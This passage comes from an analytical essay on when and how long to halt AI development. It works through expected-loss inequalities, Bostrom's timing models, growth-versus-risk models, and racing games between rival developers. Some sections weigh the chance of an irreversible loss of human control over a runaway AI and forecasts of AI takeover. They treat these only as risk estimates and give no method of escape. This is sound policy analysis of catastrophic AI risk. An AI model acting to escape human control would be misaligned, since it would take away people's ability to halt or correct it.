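The figures in the h = 0.5 column are low partly because halting first was better by only 0.6, so any new drawback to halting could have reversed the choice. The h = 1 column is a more serious problem for supporters of a halt. Even if a runaway takeoff were certain to remove the ability to stop, a 10% chance of a permanent halt would make halting first the worse choice when F is 60.

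In general, halting first is better if

C₁ + (1 − p) × r × F < p × h × (L − C₂).

The left side is the loss from halting in the first period plus the expected loss from being unable to resume. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to stop. When F is 60, h has to rise by about six percentage points to balance each percentage point added to r.

But F and L are linked, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy all the benefits that a permanent halt would forfeit. Anyone who thinks those benefits are enormous should therefore increase L as well. If both losses are ten times as large (F = 600 and L = 1,000) and the costs of halting in each period stay the same, the largest acceptable r rises from 1.1% to 8.4% at h = 0.5, and from 9.6% to about 18% at h = 1. A larger F thus weakens the case for a halt much less if the catastrophe would destroy the same benefits.

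Politics may also link r and h. If the public is hostile to AI, a government would find it easier to impose a late halt, which lowers h, but harder to lift a halt, which raises r. Both effects favor carrying on and watching. If AI companies have great influence, they could resist a late halt and would press hard to end an early one, which raises h and lowers r. Both effects favor halting first, although the companies' influence would also make a halt harder to obtain.

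Governments can lower r by writing an expiry date into a halt, so that it ends unless they renew it. But they might fail to renew it in a runaway state, and we call the chance of that failure s. The expected loss from halting first is then 4.8 + 54r + 9.2s when F is 60. An expiry date that lowers r by five percentage points reduces this loss by 2.7, so it is worth having unless it raises s by more than about 29 points. With these numbers, an early halt should probably have an expiry date. If F were 8, the same reduction in r would reduce the loss by only 0.36, and a four-point increase in s would cancel that out.

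### Is every choice irreversible?

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, he thinks they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from very large losses. Politicians also tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

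Both principles could support an early halt to AI development. But halting to keep options open is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which include the progress lost during the halt and the chance that the halt becomes permanent.

Critics object that every choice is irreversible in some sense. Nobody can relive a year spent waiting, and large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones. A rule of preserving options would therefore require people to delay every large change. In the eighteenth century, that would have meant delaying the industrial revolution, which made later generations far richer and healthier.

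This is a good objection to the claim that AI's irreversibility is enough to justify a halt. It doesn't apply to the inequality above, which allows for irreversible losses on both sides and compares their size. Some losses are also easier to recover from than others. Later growth can make up for much of the income lost during a temporary halt, but not for the lives lost. A permanent halt would be much worse, but each new generation could still choose to end it, whereas nobody would be left to reverse an extinction.

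The industrial revolution would probably have passed the test. People in 1780 had little reason to think that after a few more years of building steam engines they would be unable to stop, so h was close to zero. They would also have learned little from a delay, because the most serious long-term harm, global warming, became clear only after generations of burning coal. The delay would have kept people poor. A risky decision can turn out well, so the good outcome doesn't prove that caution would have been a mistake at the time. But the reasons for going ahead in 1780 don't apply to AI if a takeoff could be over within two years and researchers could learn a great deal during a halt.

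### What to estimate

When both choices can be irreversible, people need estimates of h, r and the two losses as well as p, the probability of a runaway state. If those losses are very large compared with the cost of a temporary halt, the inequality reduces to

p × h × L > (1 − p) × r × F.

At p = 10%, halting first is better only if h × L is more than nine times r × F. Someone who considers a permanent halt as bad as the catastrophe should halt first only if h is more than nine times r. Someone who considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as a permanent halt should halt first even if r is slightly higher than h.

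Estimating r requires different evidence from estimating h. Shutdown drills can show whether people could stop a dangerous system, but not whether a government would let developers resume. That depends on who has the authority to lift the halt, what evidence they would accept, and whether the halt continues or ends if they do nothing. If a proposal for a halt leaves these points open, r is hard to estimate, and in the running example an error of a few percentage points in r can reverse the decision.

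## How long a delay is worth under models of AI risk and benefit

Developers could delay AI to learn how dangerous it is or to make it less dangerous. Similarly, a patient might postpone risky surgery to get test results about its risks or to give the surgeon time to practice a safer technique. Only learning creates quasi-option value, which comes from being able to choose differently once the evidence arrives. Making AI safer can justify a delay even if nobody learns anything about the danger and the plan never changes.

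The running example has left out safety research so far. Suppose research during a first-period halt cuts the chance of a runaway state from 10% to 5%. If developers then resume without evidence, the expected cost is 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 9. With perfect evidence, it is 4 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.4. The table compares these costs with the earlier ones when h is 0.5.

| | Halt first, no safety gain | Halt first, danger halved | Carry on first |
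|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan without evidence | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Perfect evidence | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Value of information | 7.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With the danger halved, the evidence is worth the same under both policies, so the quasi-option value of halting falls from 2.6 to zero. Halting first is still better by 1, with or without the evidence, but only because it makes AI safer.

Safety research is also worth less to people who expect good evidence. It reduces the loss from halting first by 3 if no evidence is coming, but by only 0.4 if perfect evidence is coming, because people who can detect a runaway state in time already avoid most of the loss it would cause.

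Most models of AI timing combine the two benefits into a single number, the rate at which the risk falls while developers wait. Researchers can use them to estimate how long a delay would be worthwhile, but not how much of its value depends on someone responding to evidence.

### Where the 97% threshold comes from

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. It compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

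The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine will end aging, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

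(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

This is the one-time cost–loss rule with different numbers. Compared with a safe launch, never launching loses 1,360 years per person and a catastrophe loses 1,400, so the cost–loss ratio is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. In the running example, a permanent halt loses 12 and a catastrophe loses 100, so the ratio is 12%. The ratios differ because the two calculations make different assumptions about how much a permanent halt would forgo.

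The threshold depends heavily on whether AI ends aging. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to life, the threshold falls to 33%. If it had a 10% chance of raising remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise left it unchanged, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%. Quality of life affects the threshold less when lives are already very long. Doubling it after the launch raises the 97% threshold only to 98.6%, but the 33% threshold to 67%.

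The 97% figure applies only to a permanent ban, though people sometimes cite it against any pause. On the same assumptions, delaying a safe launch by one year loses each person about 34 years on average, or 2.4% of 1,400. On a scale where the loss from the catastrophe is 100, the loss from a one-year halt is therefore 2.4, which is less than the 4 in the running example. If a runaway state would call for a second halt of ten years, with a loss of about 21.5, halting first for a year is better when p × h is above 2.4/(100 − 21.5), or about 3.1%. When p is 10%, h must be above 31%, compared with 43.5% in the running example. Someone who accepts every number behind the 97% threshold can therefore still favor a temporary halt.

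### Waiting for AI to become safer

In Bostrom's second model, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed share each year. People should keep waiting while another year would make them more likely to live to see a successful launch.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting lowers it at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year. But people die of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year, and in 80% of cases an immediate launch would have saved them, so waiting also costs 2.0 points a year. The benefit is slightly larger, so they should wait. After eight months the risk is down to 18.6% and the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. In general, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

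(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The table gives the best delay for different starting risks.

| Annual fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
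| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and if there is almost no progress, people gain little by waiting.

Some of these results depend heavily on assumptions about the value of future life, even when the risk and the rate of safety progress stay the same. At a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it becomes 29 years, because the later centuries of a long life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay is zero again. If each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before, it is 4.4 years.

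The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8%. A life expectancy of 40 years implies an annual death rate of 2.5% only if people are equally likely to die at any age, but most deaths happen in old age. With the actual rate in the formula, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The justified delay would be slightly shorter than that because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. On the scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 100, a one-year halt at the actual death rate would be a loss of about 0.7 instead of 2.4.

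### A short pause late in development

Safety research may become much more productive once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom's multiphase model assumes such a "safety windfall" when AGI is ready to deploy. In the cases below, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, followed by 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The table shows how long developers should pause between having AGI and deploying it.

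| Risk if launched today | AGI ready now | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 10 years | Ready in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | None |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The recurring durations of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are the points at which one assumed phase of safety progress ends and a slower one begins. The advice to pause for about a year therefore largely restates the assumption that rapid progress lasts about a year. A pause of 1.3 years removes about half of the risk, so a developer who starts with a 50% risk would launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone.

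If developers can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan in Bostrom's model is often to build it quickly and then pause, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." For example, if AGI would normally take five years and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

This plan works only if people can still pause when AGI arrives, but the model has no equivalent of the closing probability h. If there were a 50% chance that nobody could hold back a finished system, the planned pause would lose half its expected value. The model also leaves out any danger from the system itself while researchers study it. One variant doubles the general death rate during the pause, for instance because other AI systems help people make weapons, which shortens the best pause at a 20% risk from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

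Bostrom also lists ways that pauses could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and discredit later ones. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends. A pause could also last indefinitely, because people may postpone the launch each time its date arrives. A permanent ban is a loss of 97 on the scale used above, so even a 2.5% chance that a one-year halt becomes permanent adds an expected loss as large as that from the year's delay. The risk that a halt becomes permanent and the opposing risk of losing the ability to stop therefore matter in this model as well.

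### What safety tests add

In the models so far, developers know the risk and choose a launch date in advance. Bostrom's last model estimates the value of information. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Developers run a test each time safety research has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk.

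If AGI is ready now, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Developers then use Bayes' rule to update the estimate, to 24% if the system passes and 64% if it fails. They update it again after each later test and use backward induction to decide whether to launch or wait. The table compares their results with those of developers who run no tests and pick one fixed pause.

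| Case | Average pause, no tests / tests | Risk at launch, no tests / tests | Gain in expected utility from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, later progress 5% a year | 3.9 / 5.1 years | 22.9% / 20.6% | 3.6% |
| AGI now, later progress 10% a year | 6.3 / 4.2 years | 15.4% / 16.9% | 3.0% |
| AGI in 5 years, progress 5% a year | 1.3 / 3.2 years | 20.2% / 17.3% | 1.3% |
| AGI in 20 years, progress 10% a year | 3.6 / 3.0 months | 4.2% / 4.2% | 0.1% |

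Tests can shorten or lengthen the average pause, because developers launch early after a run of passes and late after a run of failures. The last column shows the value of the information, which is also the quasi-option value of pausing because developers can't undo a launch and the best plan without tests is also to pause.

The first row may slightly overstate that value. Developers who will learn nothing should act on the average risk of 50%, and at that risk the multiphase model gives a pause of 1.3 years rather than 3.9. Under the paper's stated settings, the shorter pause is about 1% better.

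In this model, making AI safer is worth far more than learning how risky it is. On the same settings, a 1.3-year pause without tests raises expected utility by about 45% over an immediate launch. A perfect test that immediately revealed the starting risk would add only about 4% to that. Bostrom attributes the small gains from testing partly to infrequent, insensitive tests, but better tests would not change those gains much.

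Testing adds little value here, mainly because even the worst result would barely change the plan. If developers knew that the starting risk was 99%, their best policy would still be to launch after 6.3 years, when the risk would be 40%, because everyone alive would otherwise die of something else. Tests would be more useful to people who would refuse to launch at 40%, since a failed test could lead them to cancel the launch. The value of testing therefore depends on both the quality of the tests and how people weigh their own deaths against the end of humanity.

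### Counting future generations

Bostrom considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he included future generations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If civilization could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of its future, while extinction would lose everything that remained. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

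That comparison leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of launching AGI. In the model, humanity is most likely to survive both if it delays the launch for as long as each extra year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving until then.

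Suppose the launch risk is again 20% and falls by 10% a year. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait 29 years, until the launch risk is about 0.9%. If the background risk is 1% a year, it should wait about eight years, until the launch risk is 8.7%. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the delay was eight months and the launch risk at the end of it was 18.6%. The results differ entirely because a 2.5% annual chance that a person dies has been replaced with a much smaller annual chance that humanity goes extinct.

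Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival would accept an even higher risk. They might use better safety techniques to launch sooner rather than more safely, so spreading those techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom chose to publish the calculation for existing people first, when superintelligence could arrive before anyone completes one that looks beyond them. Häggström also doubts that existing people want what the model maximizes. Most would probably reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but many people care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, and a sum of their own life-years includes neither. Häggström would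 want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicts that people will quote the paper as general support for acceleration, even though its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that the paper's view may be one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each have some influence on the decision, but that it is not a view to endorse all things considered.

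Other critics accept that future generations matter but deny that this favors delay. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes whether utilitarians should accept the usual argument for delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI replaced humanity, eight billion people would die, but a civilization of AIs could still fill the future that humans would have had, so the loss would not be astronomical in the 2003 paper's sense.

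This reply depends on the lives of those AIs being about as valuable as human lives. Suppose the future could hold 10²³ lives, the figure used in that essay. Even a 1% chance that an AI civilization had no value, for instance because it was not conscious, would mean an expected loss of 10²¹ lives, more than 100 billion times today's population. Defending the reply therefore requires showing that AI's future would be worth as much as humanity's on average, a much stronger claim than that it might be worth something.

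### Wealth, mortality and unlimited stakes

AI could also make people richer, and how much risk that justifies depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as incomes rise. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) models a society that can use AI to raise growth, but at a constant annual risk of extinction. The model leaves out safety research and learning, so the society chooses only when to stop.

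Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the annual risk of extinction is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth 10% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss from the risk is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, so society should continue. But as people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption, and once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, society should stop.

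How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, written γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature γ | Best time to run AI | Final income, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 | 4.4% |
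| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 | 2.4% |

People who agree on AI's growth and its dangers can differ by a factor of ten in how much risk they would accept. The model assumes a steady risk, but people who fear a runaway takeoff expect the risk to rise sharply with capability.

Jones finds that society should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers mortality. In a one-time gamble with γ equal to 2, even unlimited income would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 units to 7, so people should accept at most a 14% risk of extinction to get it. If AI also doubled the length of their lives, they should accept up to 57%. Each extra year of life brings its own consumption and well-being, so extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. Bostrom's 97% figure is high for the same reason.

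Houlden extended this model by allowing safety to improve during a pause. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* was corrected in August 2025 because its code had found a local optimum instead of the best policy overall. The corrected version shows that some non-zero pauses are best. This mistake is easy to make when safety progress is uneven, because a pause of a few months can look worse than none even though a pause of several years would be better than both.

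Calculations like these stop giving useful answers when a gain or loss has no limit. When γ is 1, well-being can grow without limit as income rises, so unlimited income would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. If the loss from extinction is unlimited, any reduction in its probability justifies any finite delay. In the running example, halting first would then be better for every positive value of p × h.

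But a permanent halt might lose the same unlimited future. The finite losses from a temporary halt then no longer matter, and the choice depends on the earlier comparison between h and the chance that a temporary halt becomes permanent. Someone who finds it absurd to ignore every finite loss could cap the value of the future, discount it, or limit its influence with something like a moral parliament.

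### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

In the models above, everyone knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, regulators must write the rules before they know this. They promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, in case a rival catches up.

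The numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The group gives its 18-month takeoff a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control at full speed, and about a 40% chance under a regime in which outside assessors cap the risk. The author, Li Gan, further assumes that this regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause, and infers from the 40% figure that one month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

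Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan infers, it would take more than 30 months, and keeping both promises would be impossible whatever the regulators do.

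A "learn-then-replay" policy can keep both promises. In the terms used here, its first stage makes AI safer but provides no information about how dangerous AI is.

1. For 12 months, the company stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research.
2. It then repeats the development it would otherwise have done, exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so work that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth.
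3. It spends the remaining seven-eighths on safety research until the takeoff ends.

Both promises hold under this policy if research is at least 69% as productive as inferred. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If research is as productive as inferred, the risk is 2%.

The risk reduction requires customers to go without AI services for 30 months, which lowers the value they receive over five years by 13%. The five-year loss is this small because AI services grow rapidly, so most of their value comes in the later years. Gan reports risk and services separately and does not specify how much risk reduction would justify the loss.

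Information is still valuable here, even though the regulators can't change the rules later. If they could first establish that safety research is at least as productive as inferred, the company could stop development for only 7.5 months. Customers would then lose 4.1% of services over five years, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8%. Measuring how well safety research works could therefore be a better use of time than refining estimates of how dangerous AI is.

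The 75% figure is high compared with other forecasts. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10%. If the risk were lower and the regulators lowered the ceiling in proportion, research would have to be just as productive as before. The reduction in risk would be smaller, but customers would lose just as much.

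Companies can also reduce some of the risk without delaying development. In a companion paper, Gan models moving computing power from customers to safety research while leaving the pace of development unchanged. In this model, when customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, a starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. A fair test of a halt would compare it with this policy as well as with doing nothing.

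### When to delay

Bostrom favors a pause at the end of development, while learn-then-replay puts it at the start. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about safety research and the danger of waiting.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the value of a month's pause as

m × A − w,

where m is the share of later danger that the month's research removes, A is the danger still to come, and w is the danger from keeping the current model in use for that month. Danger here is the hazard rate added up over time, and a total of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start of the takeoff, a month's pause with ordinary safety research is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later, less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to prevent, and the current model is itself more dangerous. After month 15.9 of the 18, pausing makes a catastrophe more likely.

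Waiting to pause could be better because safety research may be more productive on more capable models, and early findings may not apply to later models. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing to safety work.

| Research productivity by the end | Early findings that still apply at the end | Best start | Fall in risk, pausing at once | Fall in risk, best start |
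|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60 points | 60 points |
| Tripled | All | At once | 60 points | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

Starting late helps noticeably only when both changes happen, and then by just three points.

The late pause does better in Bostrom's model because safety research improves much more abruptly than in Gan's. In Bostrom's model, the risk falls by 5 or 10% a year before AGI exists and at a rate of 70% a year just afterward. In Gan's, it falls by 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year, from the first day of the takeoff. An early delay makes sense if today's research can already make future models safer at that rate, while a late delay makes sense if researchers can achieve little before they have the finished system and developers can keep that system under control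 while they study it.

The closing probability also matters here, because a plan to pause in month 9 is useless if people lose the ability to pause in month 6. Neither model accounts for this possibility.

A slowdown that produces no useful safety research can increase the risk of catastrophe. If companies develop AI more slowly, each dangerous model stays in use longer before its successor replaces it. In one of Gan's examples, rules that cut capabilities research to 7.7% of computing power raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points if safety research turns out to be worthless.

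The table sets out whose interests each model counts, why delay helps, and how much delay it supports.

| Model | Ethical standpoint | Source of benefit from delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Life expectancy of people alive today | None | Launch unless the risk is above 97% |
| Bostrom, multiphase | Length and quality of life of people alive today | Making AI safer | Often a pause of months to a few years, once AGI is ready |
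| Bostrom, with safety tests | The same | Making AI safer, plus learning how dangerous it is | Let test results decide; learning adds at most about 4% in the cases above |
| *Astronomical Waste* (2003) | All future generations | Lower risk of extinction | One percentage point less risk is worth over 10 million years |
| Binder | Survival of humanity | Making AI safer | Wait until background risk outweighs further progress; 8 to 29 years in the examples above |
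| Jones | Total well-being, from income and length of life | None; stopping AI ends the annual risk | Run AI for 40 years or for less than 5, depending on curvature |
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | None stated; limits on risk and delay are given | Making AI safer | Up to a year's delay at the start of takeoff, if safety research is productive enough |

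## How rivals change the value of waiting

The models of delay discussed so far assume a single decision-maker who can always act later. A developer with rivals may lose the opportunity to one of them by waiting.

### How competition uses up the value of waiting

In an earlier example, a firm with no competitors did best to wait until a project costing 100 was worth 200. Now suppose a rival can build the same project at the same cost, and whoever builds first gets everything.

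1. If both firms plan to build at 200, each has an even chance of gaining 100. By building at 199 instead, a firm would gain 99 for certain.
2. The rival expects this and plans to build at 198, so the first firm plans to build at 197, and so on.
3. The undercutting stops at 100, where the builder gains nothing and would not mind coming second.

The plan to wait was worth 25 to the single firm when the project's value was 100, but it is worth nothing when the firm has a rival. Economists call this kind of competition a preemption game.

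Competition destroys the value of waiting only when moving first matters more to a firm than what it could learn by moving second. Tan cites a 2002 model by the economist Helen Weeds in which great uncertainty leads both firms to hold back, like marathon runners who pace each other and delay the sprint. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that AI firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

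### A catastrophe that strikes both developers

Tan applies the preemption game to two countries racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. If the AGI is unsafe, each country loses D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

Moving first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

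Moving second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, cancels because it is the same in both lines: a country that holds back still suffers the catastrophe when its rival deploys. If the winner takes everything, S is zero, and moving first is better whenever V exceeds I/π.

Suppose π is 80%, I is 8 and D is 100. Each country will deploy once AGI is worth more than 10. If it is worth 20, the expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 for moving first and −20 for moving second. Both countries would get zero if neither deployed, but neither can ensure that alone. The country that moves first breaks even only when AGI is worth 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region".

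| Loss to each country from catastrophe | Countries deploy when AGI is worth | First mover breaks even at | Both together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

A larger catastrophe widens the region by raising the break-even point without changing the point of deployment. The probability of catastrophe still affects when countries deploy, since unsafe AGI yields no prize. If π fell to 40%, countries would wait until AGI was worth 20.

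In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain.

A larger potential catastrophe can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, countries deploy once AGI is worth 3.75. If the loss would be 200, they deploy immediately, whatever AGI is worth, to stop the rival from deploying one they think is more dangerous.

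Tan therefore expects a "warning shot", a disaster short of global ruin, to change little. It might convince countries that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out. A disaster could also lower their estimate of π, a possibility Tan does not discuss. If the estimate fell from 80% to 50%, they would deploy at 16 instead of 10, still far below the new break-even point of 116. Tan acknowledges that a severe enough disaster could lead governments to change the payoffs, and this seems the most likely way for a warning shot to slow the race.

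### Liability and prize-sharing

One way to change the payoffs is to make the first mover pay a penalty if its AGI proves unsafe. The country that comes second doesn't pay, so the penalty doesn't cancel out. Tan shows that a penalty of 2D would delay deployment until the two countries together break even, at 60 in the first row of the table. A smaller penalty of 50 would also delay deployment, to 22.5.

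Nobody could collect the penalty after global ruin, so Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin. But the formula assumes that developers pay only in the 20% of cases where the AGI is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would deter them as much as a penalty of 200. Developers probably couldn't post even the smaller amount when the loss is the end of civilization.

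The other remedy is to share the prize. Countries would wait until they break even together if the one that came second received a share of

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is about 42% when D is 100 and 45% when D is 200. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. Its weakness is that the model assumes a winner who dominates everyone else, and such a winner could break the agreement.

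These results come from the May 2026 revision. The first version, Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025), has the same cancellation but no joint break-even point, no 2D rule and no formula for the share. Its liability formula gives a penalty of zero when the winner takes everything, although the paper's payoffs imply that a penalty of D is needed just to reach the first mover's break-even point.

### If the winner does not take everything

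An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, because competitors quickly copy what the leader knows and AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market.

Racing can be dangerous even if moving first improves a company's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it. The table shows what happens when being ahead matters less, or when one rule limits the computing power every company uses for capabilities research.

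| | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A lead counts half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| A lead does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the strength of competition to make the race last 18 months, so the model does not show that companies would race this fast. It does suggest that weakening the advantage of coming first could slow them a great deal. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

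Safety requirements without a speed limit also have a limited effect in this model. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address speed. If every company in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because they would race faster.

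More competitors make the race more dangerous. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as countries do in the suicide region.

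### If rivals respond to restraint

In an early racing model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The value of arriving first weakens their incentive to be careful. They choose only once, so no team can slow down in response to another's restraint. Tan's cancellation of the catastrophe's size also depends on the rival deploying if the first country holds back. If the rival would hold back too, waiting prevents the catastrophe, so its size matters again.

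In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit, because once the danger is high enough, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. The greater the chance of disaster, the earlier this limit comes.

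The point at which rival firms stop developing AI may still be very dangerous. A firm stops when the chance of disaster from further development exceeds the percentage by which that development would raise its profits if its rival stood still. If another year of development would raise profits by 30%, firms may continue until the hazard rate reaches 30% a year.

When firms learn of a stop only after a delay, they may go past the limit, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. They may also race to disaster if each suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm then loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop. In one example, each firm believes there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of three periods, both may stop at once. With a delay of one period, they always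 race to disaster. A firm benefits from stopping first only when the delay is about half a period.

Firms in this model can never resume development after stopping, so it describes permanent stops better than temporary halts. It still fits what two developers have said about a pause. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

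### What a lost lead adds to the cost of halting

A country that halts alone uses up some of its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets its limit on delay using *AI Futures Project* estimates, which put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader halted, the rival would need about a year to catch up.

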